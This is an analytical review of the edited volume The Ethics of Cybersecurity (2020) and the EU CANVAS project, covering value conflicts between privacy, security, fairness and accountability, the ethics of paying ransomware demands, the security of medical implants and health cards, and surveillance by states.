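# The Ethics of Cybersecurity (2020), edited by Markus Christen, Bert Gordijn and Michele Loi

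## Origin, structure and account of conflicting values

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and networks against attack, human error and technical failure. It raises moral questions. A security team may have to read other people's traffic to find an intruder, and someone who discovers a flaw in a product has to decide whom to tell. *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* (2020) is a collection of 18 chapters on such questions, edited by Markus Christen, Bert Gordijn and Michele Loi. Springer published it as an open-access book, free to read and share. Christen and Loi worked at the University of Zurich and Gordijn at Dublin City University. The contributors include philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, along with a hospital group's privacy officer, a malware analyst for the Swiss government and a former Canadian disarmament ambassador.

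### The CANVAS project

The book grew out of CANVAS (Constructing an Alliance for Value-driven Cybersecurity), a project that ran from September 2016 to October 2019. The University of Zurich's *H2020-Project* page lists eleven participants: nine universities, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The overall budget was €1,569,050, according to the ADAPT Centre's *CANVAS* page. The European Union provided about €1 million of that, as the trade magazine Computable reported at the launch. The other funder was the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation.

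The European Commission classed the grant as a coordination and support action, a type that mainly funds networking and exchange. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research-results service, engineers, lawyers and philosophers had worked on cybersecurity for years, "although from very specific angles", but lacked a community that connected them. CANVAS therefore set out to organise what they already knew. It concentrated on three sectors with different value profiles: health, business and finance, and policing and national security.

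In 2017 the consortium wrote four white papers, which became the baseline for the book. *Canvas White Paper 1* (Yaghmaei, van de Poel and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the ethical literature. The other three dealt with EU law, existing evidence on what citizens and governments think about cyber threats, and the main technical challenges. The ethics paper found that writers in all three sectors treat cybersecurity as an instrumental value, worth having for the sake of something else, which people may therefore trade against values such as usability or accessibility.

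The editors complained that scholars took up these problems piecemeal. Many papers discussed big data and privacy, but they treated cybersecurity, if at all, only as a tool for protecting or undermining privacy. Ethical hacking, secret stocks of software flaws, health data and encryption each had a separate discussion, and Christen, Gordijn and Loi wanted "a coherent and integrative view". They named as exceptions the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, who had worked on the subject systematically for years, and Mary Manjikian, who had published a broad introduction in 2017.

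For *A Review of Value-Conflicts in Cybersecurity* (2017), Christen, Gordijn and colleagues searched two scholarly databases and found 266,343 cybersecurity papers in Scopus and 78,446 in the Web of Science. Papers that mention privacy or data protection outnumbered those that mention any of autonomy, dignity, equality, fairness, justice and responsibility by more than six to one in Scopus and more than four to one in the Web of Science. But engineers write "privacy" and "data protection" in papers that contain no ethical argument, so these ratios probably overstate how far privacy dominated the ethical discussion. Privacy's share fell over time in Scopus but rose in the Web of Science, and the team had not yet found out why.

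### How the book is built

The chapters fall into three parts. "Foundations" introduces the technical, ethical and legal concepts, with a focus mostly on EU law. "Problems" covers the three CANVAS sectors, along with hacking, propaganda and conflict between states. "Recommendations" is for those who have to act, including security firms, hospital staff, diplomats and companies tempted to strike back at their attackers. The editors left out cryptocurrencies and most of the ways artificial intelligence might help attackers and defenders, and suggested these topics for a later book.

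Dominik Herrmann and Henning Pridöhl, computer scientists at the University of Bamberg, begin the Foundations with the goals of information security. Confidentiality means preventing unauthorised access to information. Integrity means preventing, or at least detecting, unauthorised changes to data. Availability means preventing unauthorised deletion or disruption, so that users can reach data and services when they need them. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, is an attack on availability. All three definitions depend on an earlier decision about who is authorised to do what with the data. An engineer can enforce that decision but has no technical way to tell whether it is just.

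### Values and value clusters

Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, wrote the chapter on values and their conflicts. He thinks the familiar view that citizens gain security by giving up privacy is too simple, because privacy and security often support each other and other values are also at stake.

Van de Poel defines a value as a dimension along which people judge how good something is. He borrows the phrase "varieties of goodness" from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. A records system can be good with respect to privacy and bad with respect to security, and van de Poel assumes that no master value, such as happiness, lies behind both. People have reason to respond positively to a value. Sometimes the fitting response is to get as much of the value as possible, and sometimes it is to respect a certain minimum. The account is therefore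 open both to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and to deontologists, who start from duties and reasons. The kind of response required also affects how often values conflict. An official who must maximise privacy will constantly run into security requirements, while one who must only respect a minimum may rarely do so.

Because values can be subdivided almost endlessly, van de Poel groups them into clusters. The values in a cluster address similar moral concerns and give similar reasons for action. He identifies four clusters in cybersecurity.

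| Cluster | Values in it | Wrongs it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | individual and national security, cybersecurity, information security (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | data breaches, corrupted data, cybercrime, cyberwar |
| Privacy | privacy, moral autonomy, dignity, identity, personhood, liberty, anonymity, confidentiality | secret bulk collection of personal data, unauthorised transfer of data to third parties |
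| Fairness | justice, equality, accessibility, freedom from bias, non-discrimination, democracy, civil liberties | threats or defences that burden some people more than others, or that weaken democratic rights |
| Accountability | transparency, openness, explainability | security measures that harm people while those responsible give no account of them |

In addition to the clusters, some values belong to a particular domain, such as health in medicine. These depend on technical qualities like reliability, compatibility and ease of use, which van de Poel counts as morally relevant because a hospital cannot promote health with a system its nurses cannot operate. The categories overlap, since confidentiality appears under both security and privacy, and national security is both part of the security cluster and a domain value.

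Van de Poel includes autonomy in the privacy cluster instead of giving it a separate one. He argues that people whose thoughts and actions are always known to others lose some of their capacity to decide for themselves. This link also helps him respond to the case of an offender who might invoke privacy to withhold information and escape responsibility. If the right to control one's data rests on moral autonomy, he replies, it comes with a willingness to answer for one's actions, so the offender cannot claim it as easily.

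Some losses of autonomy have little to do with information, so an analyst who thinks of the privacy cluster only as a matter of data could easily miss them. In the 2017 review, Christen and colleagues warn that a company hunting for malicious insiders may disproportionately restrict the freedom and autonomy of its staff. Locking employees out of tools they need can do that without anyone reading their messages. Principlism, which later chapters apply, makes respect for autonomy a principle in its own right.

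### What counts as a conflict

Values rarely contradict each other in the abstract. Whether they collide depends on the situation, on what is technically possible and on how people define them. Privacy in the sense of secrecy clashes with transparency more readily than privacy in the sense of control over one's data. Van de Poel settles on a definition with three conditions:

1. Someone must choose between at least two options, and at least two values bear on the choice.
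2. At least two of those values pick out different options as best.
3. No single value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of the other, however large.

A case from the editors' introduction illustrates the definition. A government's computer emergency response team is fighting a ransomware attack. It can shut down the servers the criminals use to collect payments. This would wreck their business and deter later attacks, but victims with encrypted files could no longer buy the key and would never recover their data.

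The team has two options, but it is harder to say which two values conflict. Protecting future victims and recovering current victims' files are both matters of security, since the security cluster includes availability. If security is a single value here, the second condition is not met, and the dispute is over whose security comes first.

Van de Poel's framework allows two ways to count this case as a conflict of values. One, which he mentions as a possibility, is to treat one person's security as not quite the same value as another's, but then almost any policy that helps some people more than others would count as one. The better way is to bring in fairness, because a shutdown makes people who have already suffered an attack bear a loss for the safety of strangers. Security then favours closing the servers, and fairness favours leaving them up until the present victims have their files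 back. The third condition also holds, because few people would destroy a thousand victims' records to prevent one trivial infection, or expose thousands to ruin so that one victim could recover an unimportant file. The case therefore qualifies, and applying the conditions shows that the disagreement is mainly about who should bear a loss.

### Privacy and security

Van de Poel distinguishes five ways in which privacy and security can relate, and in three of them one value supports or requires the other. Monitoring all the traffic on a cable increases security but reduces privacy. Limited, targeted monitoring can protect privacy, because it catches intruders before they leak personal data. Privacy in a computer system also requires some security, since limits on who may see a file only work if someone can enforce them. Complete anonymity protects privacy but reduces security, because malicious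 people can hide behind it. Privacy can also make a system safer, because criminals who know little about its users find it harder to write the personalised fraudulent emails known as spear phishing.

Some philosophers have proposed a fixed ranking for cases where values conflict. Himma puts security first, arguing in a 2016 essay that without some degree of security people may have no life at all, let alone a free and autonomous one. His 2007 article *Privacy Versus Security* had already addressed this thesis and criticized the belief that privacy rights are absolute. In his example, a psychologist may keep a patient's secret when disclosure would prevent only a minor property crime, but not when disclosure is necessary to prevent a murder.

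Adam Moore argues the opposite, that privacy and accountability trump security. He criticizes four common arguments for giving up privacy: that officials deserve trust, that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, that security always comes first, and that people hand over their data voluntarily. Van de Poel finds the criticism convincing but does not think Moore's conclusion follows, because there could still be other, good arguments for sacrificing some privacy.

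His general objection to both writers is that their rankings are too general, since it is very unlikely that either value takes priority in every imaginable situation. This is surely right against trumping in the strict sense, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it, such as recording everyone's communications for ever to prevent one act of petty fraud.

It is less clear that Himma ever held the strict view. He admits that a small gain in security does not justify every loss of privacy, and van de Poel wonders in a footnote whether Himma's point is really about how central security is to a good life. Himma also did not expect his principle to settle particular disputes. He accepted the general reasoning behind the USA PATRIOT Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001, but rejected its provision on library records because he doubted that inspecting them made anyone safer.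 If a measure brings no security, the principle has no real conflict to resolve.

The two still differ on whether security starts with more weight than privacy. Himma relies partly on the distinction between things that are good in themselves and things that are good as means. Van de Poel suggests that privacy and personal security may both be "enabling" values, preconditions of a good life that nothing else can replace. If so, that distinction cannot rank them, though they need not be equal. People must be alive to enjoy privacy, so Himma's ordering remains plausible where lives are in danger, as when someone attacks a heart monitor. It is much less useful for judging measures that protect money or convenience.

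Van de Poel sees the real conflicts clustering at two extremes, where someone collects all the data or nobody collects any, and his own remedy is to design measures that fall between them. He would have people ask which data a measure needs and how much, who should have access, and how long to keep the data. The answers depend on the setting. Here he draws on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, according to which information should flow in ways that suit the sphere in which people shared it, so that what patients tell a physician, for example, should not reach their employer.

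In the 2017 review, Christen and colleagues give the example of a security firm that monitors a client's network for intruders and finds signs that some of the client's own employees are attacking an outside target. The firm gained access to protect the client. Passing the evidence to the police would move it into another sphere with other rules. Who may see the data then becomes an urgent question, which the original contract may never have addressed.

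Van de Poel adds that people might consent to monitoring, since they value their own security. That would reduce the conflict for anyone who understands privacy as control. But Christen and colleagues caution in their 2017 review that large stores of data give their holders power over other people. They think this can be a problem even when everyone has consented or the data are anonymous.

### Security and accountability

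Van de Poel considers the tension between security and accountability "very real". Governments and companies decide on security measures that affect people who depend on them, and this imbalance of power is reason enough for them to explain themselves, even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. But attackers adapt to whatever they learn about a system's defences, so full disclosure can weaken the protection it describes. Similarly, software flaws that a state keeps secret in order to exploit them lose their use once it reveals them.

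He proposes letting parliamentary committees or special cybersecurity councils question the decision-makers behind closed doors, under a duty not to publish what would help an attacker. He concedes that such bodies would probably deliver neither full accountability nor full security, but hopes they would serve both better than existing arrangements do.

Citizens who cannot see the measures must now trust the committee, so a version of the plea to "just trust us", Moore's first target, remains. Van de Poel does not specify who should appoint the committee's members, what expertise they need or what they should do if an agency misleads them. His discussion of privacy and accountability offers a partial answer, since he notes there that it can be enough to disclose in general terms how someone reached a decision. A committee could reduce how much the public has to take on trust by publishing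 the criteria by which an agency decides to keep a software flaw secret, and how often it does so, without naming any flaw.

### Hard cases

In the CORDIS article *European experts resolve cybersecurity's social issues*, CANVAS's sponsors credit the project with the first context-dependent framework for resolving ethical conflicts in cybersecurity. Christen's more modest statement in the same article, that there is no "easy fix", describes van de Poel's chapter better.

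The method settles some cases. If targeted monitoring catches nearly as many intruders as total surveillance and exposes far fewer people, hardly anyone has reason to prefer total surveillance, and the choice doesn't require a theory of how much privacy is worth. Van de Poel and two co-authors argued in 2012 that people who face a moral dilemma have a further duty to look for options that remove it, now or in future. The diagram of value tensions in the 2017 review, which van de Poel reproduces, shows where to look. In it, Christen and colleagues show cybersecurity directly supporting the prevention of harm, and they trace its conflicts with other values to the monitoring, economic cost and personal effort that security measures involve. Monitoring threatens privacy and can lead to discrimination. Costs raise questions of social justice, and effort falls hardest on people who struggle with,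 say, one more password. A designer who finds a cheaper or less intrusive measure can therefore relieve a tension without giving up any security. However, the diagram assigns no weights to its arrows and leaves out accountability.

Some conflicts leave designers little room for compromise. The 2017 review mentions Rejo Zenger, an employee of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, who ran a server in the Tor network, which hides the origin of internet traffic. Hackers probably used his server in their attack on the Democratic Party during the 2016 American elections. Zenger accepted that such servers help hackers but thought them justified because whistle-blowers also need them. Someone has to decide whether protecting whistle-blowers justifies helping hackers. Choosing which data to keep, and for how long, does little to avoid that decision, because a network that kept records of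 its users would no longer give them anonymity.

Security firms face a similar limit when they choose how aggressively to block suspected intrusions. A stricter setting can stop more attacks, but monitoring also risks accusing the wrong person. Christen and colleagues call the right setting "absolutely a subjective issue" that depends on context. A military network may need a stricter setting than a hospital. This advice is sensible, but it does not specify which setting the hospital should choose.

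A further difficulty is that van de Poel's method lets analysts define a value more specifically for the case at hand, and some definitions remove the conflict. An agency that wants to read people's messages could adopt a narrow definition of privacy and report no conflict. Van de Poel guards against this by requiring that a specification be a proper response to the value, but what counts as proper is again a matter of judgement, and that judgement may well fall to the agency itself.

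The emergency response team is in much the same position. It might find a better option, such as seizing the servers and recovering the keys before shutting everything down. If it cannot, the questions about collecting and storing data do not help, because the dispute is not about data collection. Van de Poel holds that fairness guarantees everyone a minimum of basic rights, including some personal security, but present and future victims can both appeal to that. The team would have to estimate how many attacks a shutdown would prevent, how soon the criminals could find new servers and how badly the present victims would suffer, and then decide how to weigh a certain loss today against a probable one later. Van de Poel does not say how to weigh them, but he asks powerful actors to give their reasons, especially where no single balance is best. Publishing those reasons would have some value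 because it would let the victims challenge the decision, but only after the team had made it.

Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021) still saw disagreement about which ethical framework best suits cybersecurity, and proposed one based on principlism.

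## Business and health care: ransom demands, implants and health cards

When criminals encrypt a company's files, the company has to decide whether to pay them. Gwenyth Morgan and Bert Gordijn examine that decision in the book's business chapter. It is much like the choice the emergency response team faced between helping people who had already lost their files and protecting people whom the same criminals would attack next.

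They chose the topic because they found almost nothing on it in the ethical literature. Morgan explains in her doctoral thesis, *Ethical Issues in Cybersecurity* (2021), that she reviewed 1,451 papers by title and abstract for the business part of the CANVAS ethics white paper. Only 23 discussed ethics, cybersecurity and business in any significant way, and she then followed up their bibliographies. In the chapter's count of the resulting literature, 27 sources discuss privacy, 26 data protection and 23 trust, but only 8 discuss autonomy. Fairness, justice and equality are not among the 15 issues listed, although the reviewers had included all three words in their search terms. Some of the concern may appear under accessibility, which 19 sources discuss and which van de Poel counts as part of fairness.

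### Whom a business must care for

Morgan and Gordijn start from stakeholder theory, which the management scholar Edward Freeman founded in 1984. Under this theory, managers should consider everyone with a stake in the firm, not only shareholders, and Freeman counted everyone the firm affects as a stakeholder. Daniel Engster, who combines the theory with the ethics of care, thinks no firm could look after so many people. His care-based stakeholder approach covers only those whose survival and functioning depend directly on what the firm does: shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers, competitors and the local community.

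A firm can give only limited care, and Engster offers three principles for distributing it. Under the proximity principle, a firm should first look after people who are close to it in place, time or culture, because it understands their needs better. The relational principle gives priority to people who depend on the firm, and the urgency principle to those who cannot survive or function without help. If interests still conflict, Engster generally puts shareholders and employees first, but ranks health and safety above even the firm's survival.

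Morgan and Gordijn add hackers and the general public to Engster's list. They include hackers because the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics extends to security researchers. They include the public because the same code puts the public first, and because an attack can threaten the survival of people who have no dealings with the company, which meets Engster's own test. Their case for the public is sound, but their case for hackers is weaker, since a code of conduct gives hackers duties and does not show that a company owes them care. Morgan and Gordijn themselves exclude malicious hackers from the people a company must protect.

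### Demands to patch and demands to pay

A grey hat hacker breaks into a system without permission, tells the owner about a flaw and threatens to publish it unless the owner fixes it by a deadline. A black hat hacker breaks in for malicious purposes, such as locking a company's data until it pays. Morgan and Gordijn place both on one spectrum of ransom, because each makes a demand and punishes refusal.

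They conclude that a business has a responsibility to patch a flaw that a grey hat reports, and should negotiate a reasonable deadline for doing so. All its stakeholders could suffer if a black hat exploited the flaw, and businesses have less and less time to react once a flaw is published. A worm exploited one flaw 336 days after Microsoft announced it in October 2000. When Microsoft published a bulletin covering eight flaws in December 2015, exploits already existed for two of them.

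This is a good argument for patching, but the grey hat adds little to it, since a company that learned of the same flaw from an employee would have the same reasons to fix it. Whether a stranger may break in and set an ultimatum is a separate question. Most of the writers Morgan and Gordijn cite condemn grey hats for acting without consent. Morgan and Gordijn are more lenient, and suggest that the ACM code could be read as condoning an intrusion that serves the public good. They also admit that publishing an unpatched flaw helps criminals, while keeping quiet leaves users with a false sense of security.

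Morgan and Gordijn argue that a business facing a ransom demand from a black hat should first look for a free decryption tool and, if none exists, negotiate and be willing to pay a reduced price. In support, they cite a study that put the average ransom between £350 and £1,407, and the cost of downtime to small and medium-sized European firms at £71 million. When researchers at the security company F-Secure contacted four ransomware groups, three negotiated, with an average discount of 29%, and all four extended their deadlines.

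The evidence is weak. The £71 million is a total for all the firms affected, so it does not show that any one firm would lose more from downtime than from a ransom. Four groups are also a small sample. Morgan and Gordijn assume, for the sake of argument, that the criminals supply a working key and do not sell the data, although they write in the same chapter that black hats cannot be trusted.

### The next victims

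A more serious weakness is that Morgan and Gordijn give almost no weight to future victims. They do quote No More Ransom, a website on which Europol, the Dutch police and the company McAfee warn victims that payment only confirms "that ransomware works". They also argue that demands would probably rise if every business paid in full without question, but they do not ask what would happen if every business followed their own advice. A 29% discount still leaves the criminals with 71% of what they asked for, and a gang that expects haggling can ask for more. Morgan and Gordijn count the general public's interest in getting services back but overlook its interest in avoiding further attacks.

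Engster's principles partly explain the omission. Future victims are usually strangers to the company, so they have lower priority on grounds of both proximity and dependence. His exception for health and safety favors them, though. If a ransom helps to finance an attack on a hospital, the patients' safety should matter more than the survival of the company that paid. A defender of payment can reply that one ransom adds very little to a criminal industry, whereas the company's own loss is certain and may put it out of business. That is a fair reply for a single firm, but every victim can make it, and their payments together sustain the industry.

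Morgan reached the opposite conclusion in her thesis, which Gordijn supervised. She replaced Engster's approach with a theory that Robert Phillips based on John Rawls's principle of fair play. According to Phillips, an organisation owes fairness to those whose contributions it has voluntarily accepted, in proportion to what it has gained from them. These normative stakeholders typically include shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers and the local community. Competitors, the news media, the police and the attacker are only derivative stakeholders, who matter because they can help or harm the organisation and its normative stakeholders.

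Phillips does not distinguish between short-term and long-term interests, so Morgan adds the distinction. In the first six months after an attack, paying seems to suit every normative stakeholder, because it may get the business running again quickly. Over the following year it works against them, since it funds more attacks, marks the company as a payer and may raise the price of insurance. Because Phillips tells managers to choose whatever keeps the cooperation going, Morgan gives the long term priority and concludes that organisations should not pay, except in rare cases, such as when refusal would hasten the firm's collapse. The figures had also worsened. She cites an average payment of $220,298 in the first quarter of 2021, and a survey in which victims who paid recovered only 65% of their encrypted data.

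The thesis gives future victims more weight, but mainly where the company's own prospects are also at stake, and it drops the general public from its list of stakeholders. If a company could pay in secret and be sure of never being attacked again, much of Morgan's case against paying would disappear, although the harm to strangers would be the same. Her exception may also be more common than she expects, because small firms often lack the reserves to survive a long shutdown.

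### Bans, stolen data and fines

A legal ban tackles the collective problem directly, since criminals have less reason to attack organisations that cannot pay. In July 2025, the British government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, as Leiu reported in *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector* (2025). The ban would also cover local government, according to Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that other businesses would have to notify the government before they paid.

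An article from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank (RUSI's *Ransomware*), warned that the plan could do more harm than good to national security. The ban also raises an ethical difficulty because it would apply to public hospitals, where refusing to pay may endanger patients. It would remove the choice to pay in the cases where Engster's exception for health supports paying most.

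How much a hospital gains by paying depends on what the criminals have done. Bayerlein, Bendiek and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector*, analysed 351 significant attacks on health care between 2022 and 2025. They found that even ransomware groups aimed less to encrypt patient data than to steal them and threaten to publish them. A decryption key does nothing about stolen copies, and the hospital cannot check whether the thieves have deleted them. Morgan and Gordijn's assumption that criminals keep their word therefore matters more now than when they wrote. A key can still be useful, because 137 of the attacks put systems out of action for days or weeks.

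A company that quietly pays a ransom may also break the law on reporting data breaches. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires companies to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours. Article 83(4) caps fines for violating that article at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Morgan and Gordijn wrongly give the maximum as 4% of annual returns, and Morgan repeats the figure in her thesis.

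The 4% ceiling applies to other infringements, which the law firm Bird & Bird lists in its guide to the regulation. They include violating the basic principles of data processing or people's rights over their data, and defying a regulator's order. A company that hid a breach could face the 4% ceiling only if it had also committed one of these infringements.

### Four principles and four technical aims

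In the book's health chapter, Karsten Weber and Nadine Kleine focus more on the harm that defences can cause than on what to do after an attack. They analyse this harm with principlism, the approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics. Its principle of respect for autonomy means leaving people free to decide and giving them the information they need. Nonmaleficence forbids harming them, and beneficence requires contributing to their welfare. Justice, which Weber and Kleine find the hardest to define, here means fair opportunities, no unfair discrimination and no waste of scarce resources.

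Critics object that principlism neglects the emotional and personal side of decisions, oversimplifies moral problems and is less universal than claimed. Weber and Kleine accept some of this criticism, but use principlism as a starting point because they can map four aims of health-care computing onto its principles. They had already worked on such a mapping with Loi, Christen and colleagues in *Cybersecurity in health* (2019).

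| Technical aim | Weber and Kleine | Loi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and quality of services | beneficence; efficiency also serves justice | mostly beneficence |
| Privacy and confidentiality | autonomy | mostly autonomy and nonmaleficence |
| Usability | nonmaleficence, justice | mostly justice; also nonmaleficence and autonomy |
| Safety | nonmaleficence, beneficence | mostly nonmaleficence |

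Loi and colleagues connect privacy with nonmaleficence because a leak can expose a patient to discrimination or blackmail. They connect usability with autonomy because a patient whose implant sends readings wirelessly can live more freely outside the hospital. Both links are reasonable, but the same researchers included them in one paper and left them out of the other, so the mapping depends partly on judgement. It can help a designer notice whom a technical choice might hurt, but not decide how much each principle should count.

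### Implants

Pacemakers, insulin pumps and other implants increasingly have wireless connections, which let doctors monitor patients and adjust the devices without surgery. An attacker could use the same connection to steal data, change an insulin dose or switch off a pacemaker. Weber and Kleine knew of no real attack of this kind and thought one fairly unlikely, because it is complicated and attackers who want money have easier targets. But researchers had shown it was possible, and in 2017 the American regulator announced that almost half a million pacemakers needed a security update.

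Encryption would make such an attack harder, but manufacturers often use weak encryption or none because an implant has to be small and light, which limits its battery and storage. Loi and colleagues explain that encryption and authentication slow the device's response and use more energy, so the battery runs down sooner and surgeons have to operate to replace the device.

Safety is at stake on both sides, so this is not simply a conflict between privacy and safety. Loi and colleagues list an attack that drains the battery until the implant stops working, which means that weak protection can lead to an operation too. The principle of nonmaleficence therefore supports both encrypting and not encrypting.

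The designer needs an estimate of the risks. If encryption shortened a battery's life from ten years to eight, surgeons would replace about 125 implants a year among 1,000 patients, instead of 100. The designer would have to compare the risks of those 25 additional operations a year with the number and severity of the attacks that encryption prevents. These numbers are illustrative, and neither publication offers real ones. Without real numbers, nobody can tell whether encryption would harm patients more than it protects them.

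Access control prevents strangers from tampering with an implant by allowing only authorised people to send it commands, but it can also obstruct emergency care. A patient may arrive unconscious at a hospital that lacks the right device or secret key, and doctors may need to reprogram or disable the implant at once. A compromise might be to accept emergency commands only from equipment that touches the patient's body. This would keep out remote attackers, but not someone standing beside the patient.

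### The German health card

Germany's electronic Health Card was meant to hold prescriptions, vaccinations, examination results and emergency data. Discussion began in 2004 and development in 2006, but the project stopped in 2009 over fears that its costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Weber and Kleine write that the nationwide introduction had not begun by 2019. But they also cite a 2018 study in which the card made it easier to verify patients' insurance, so doctors were evidently using it for some purposes by then. Many doctors expected extra work and expense from the card and saw little medical benefit in it.

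A patient needs both the card and a PIN to open most of the data. This protects the records if someone steals the card, but elderly or disabled people may struggle with the PIN. Weber and Kleine think it very likely that some will write it on the card or tell it to medical staff. The PIN would then protect these patients less than others, and their data might be little safer than with the card alone. Weber and Kleine note that the 2018 study hardly examined usability, so nobody knew how many people would be affected.

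The conflict would remain in a simpler system. Loi and colleagues imagine a health record with easy access through weak authentication and a single privacy setting for everyone. People with little technical skill could use it as well as anyone else, which serves justice. But patients could no longer decide who sees which data, and the weak authentication would put the privacy of the most vulnerable at risk.

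The cost of security is also a matter of justice. In a system like Germany's, everyone who pays for health insurance shares it. Where people insure their own risks, as Weber and Kleine say they do in the United States, only those who can afford well-protected technology may get it.

### Deciding case by case

Weber and Kleine conclude that such conflicts "must be reconsidered on a case-by-case basis". Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles, and critics complain that this leaves the priorities to whoever makes the decision. Weber and Kleine reply that nothing better may be possible in many conflicts. They ask designers to make their reasons transparent so that others can question and revise the decision. They also mention the demand that patients and other stakeholders take part in the design, but warn that participation raises its own moral problems.

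This advice suits a doctor better than an engineer. A doctor can explain the risks to a particular patient and ask what the patient prefers. The engineer who designs a pacemaker's access control has to treat the whole product as one "case", deciding years in advance for thousands of people whose circumstances differ. Someone has to decide how much battery life to give up for encryption, which data to leave open in an emergency and how much inconvenience to impose on people who forget their PINs.

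Some of these decisions can wait until a patient receives the device. When Dick Cheney was US vice president, doctors turned off the wireless function of his pacemaker because of security risks. Unlike most patients, a politician whom many people might want to kill has good reason to give up remote monitoring. Manufacturers could offer that choice more widely, but they would still have to choose the default setting, which most patients would probably keep.

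Loi and colleagues consider a general rule that respect for autonomy should take priority, as it often does in modern medical ethics. They see some reason to extend it to cybersecurity but call for more research before anyone adopts it. Even if adopted, the rule would not settle how to design the health card, because detailed privacy controls increase the autonomy of people who can operate them and may reduce that of people who cannot. The designer would still have to decide whose autonomy comes first.

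David Koeppe, of the Berlin hospital group Vivantes, gives more specific instructions in the book's guidance for medical professionals. He says a hospital or practice should list everything it does with personal data, analyse the risks and choose protective measures in proportion to them. It should also record why it decided against a measure, which would provide some of the transparency that Weber and Kleine ask for. If protection costs too much, Koeppe thinks the hospital should give up that use of the data rather than leave it unprotected.

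He also accepts that urgent care can take priority over identity checks. A networked glucose meter may normally require the identity of the patient and the nurse, but in an emergency it must work at once, and the hospital needs a procedure for assigning the reading to the right patient afterwards. He is stricter about patient records, and considers it unacceptable for hundreds or thousands of employees to have access to one. He warns hospitals not to give in too easily when staff complain that restrictions obstruct their work.

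In his sample ratings for a patient record, the need for confidentiality is "very high" and the need for availability only "high". A hospital that copied these ratings would treat a leaked record as worse than one its doctors cannot open. That may be right for a psychiatric clinic, but an emergency department would have good reason to reverse the order.

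## National security: infrastructure, surveillance and conduct between states

Hospitals, power stations, banks and telephone networks are part of a country's critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger the whole society. Governments protect these systems by means that hospitals and companies lack, such as monitoring communications, hacking suspects' phones and collecting software flaws to use against enemies. In the book's chapter on national security, *Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure*, Viganò, Loi and Yaghmaei (2020) ask which values these means put at risk.

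*The Ethics of Cybersecurity* takes the national security papers from the CANVAS ethics white paper of 2017, sorts them by value conflict, and adds newer work on infrastructure and AI. A summary table lists nine papers. Security conflicts with data protection in two of them, with accessibility in another two, and with connectivity, equity, legality and surveillance in one each. The ninth, by Dunn Cavelty, describes a conflict between the security of the state and the security of individuals.

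The table is a loose guide. It includes surveillance, which is a means rather than a value, and some entries only describe a danger, such as criminals trying harder to steal information as it becomes more valuable. Van de Poel defines a value conflict as requiring a choice between at least two options, and these entries involve no such choice. The gaps Viganò and colleagues found in the literature are more informative. Most papers discussed a single value and neglected both the damage that security measures can do to democracy and the power that large stores of data give their holders.

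### Why connected infrastructure invites surveillance

The control systems of dams and power stations used to be relatively isolated, and few outsiders understood their unusual designs. Companies have since connected them to public networks, for instance to monitor equipment in real time, and added off-the-shelf components. Viganò and colleagues write that this mixture is in a sense "the worst of all worlds" for security. Attackers know the standard parts, security specialists may not understand the old ones, and each system needs its own expensive protection.

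A government that cannot secure its infrastructure at an acceptable price may turn to surveillance and retaliation instead. Surveillance reduces citizens' privacy unequally, because some people can afford better protection than others. Retaliation requires tools for attacking other states, which then trust the government less and build tools of their own. Someone may eventually misuse those tools against citizens, which would reduce their privacy further.

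Viganò and colleagues write in the abstract that their chapter "demonstrates" that connectedness intensifies conflicts between values, but in the text they call this chain of events a hypothesis. "Hypothesis" is the better word, because each of the four case studies illustrates only part of the chain. In one, hackers broke into the controls of a dam near New York in 2013 and into the networks of Calpine, a company with 82 power plants. They took passwords and engineering drawings, but the intrusion was discovered before they had damaged the power grid. Viganò and colleagues consider the attacks Iran's retaliation for Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged machinery at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

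The case supports the claim that attacks provoke counter-attacks, but not the first step of the chain, since Stuxnet was meant to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, not to make up for weak defences at home. Calpine's networks were also outdated and poorly protected, so spending on ordinary security might have kept the hackers out.

AI can make these conflicts worse. Attackers can deceive the AI in self-driving cars or hospital diagnostic tools, and use AI to search for software flaws. Defenders can use it to find and patch flaws, as competing systems did in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Viganò and colleagues fear that experts will lose their skills if they leave this work to machines, and that states will use AI weapons to retaliate. They also warn about face recognition, citing a 2012 study in which it performed worse on women, Black people and young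 people. Better data would not remove all such unfairness, because some measures of fairness conflict with each other or with accuracy.

### Whose security a measure protects

Van de Poel argues that national security matters morally because it helps to protect individuals. A secret surveillance programme can therefore defeat its own purpose if people lose more personal security through it than they gain. He holds that everyone must keep a minimum of personal security, privacy and civil liberties, though secrecy makes it hard for citizens to check that they do. Above that minimum he accepts unequal benefits, since some people face greater threats than others and some inequality may be necessary for better protection overall.

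A case from Italy shows how a measure can fall below that minimum. Police there used Exodus, a spy program for smartphones, to collect suspects' messages, locations and recordings. Its developer hid it in more than 20 apps in Google's official store. Exodus was supposed to check whether a phone belonged to a suspect, but it installed itself on any phone that downloaded one of the apps. It also opened a connection that let anyone on the same Wi-Fi network break into the phone. According to Google, fewer than 1,000 phones in Italy were infected.

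The innocent owners lost personal security as well as privacy, because strangers could hack their phones. Viganò and colleagues add that Apple screens apps more strictly than Google but sells more expensive phones, so wealthier people had better protection from the police's mistake.

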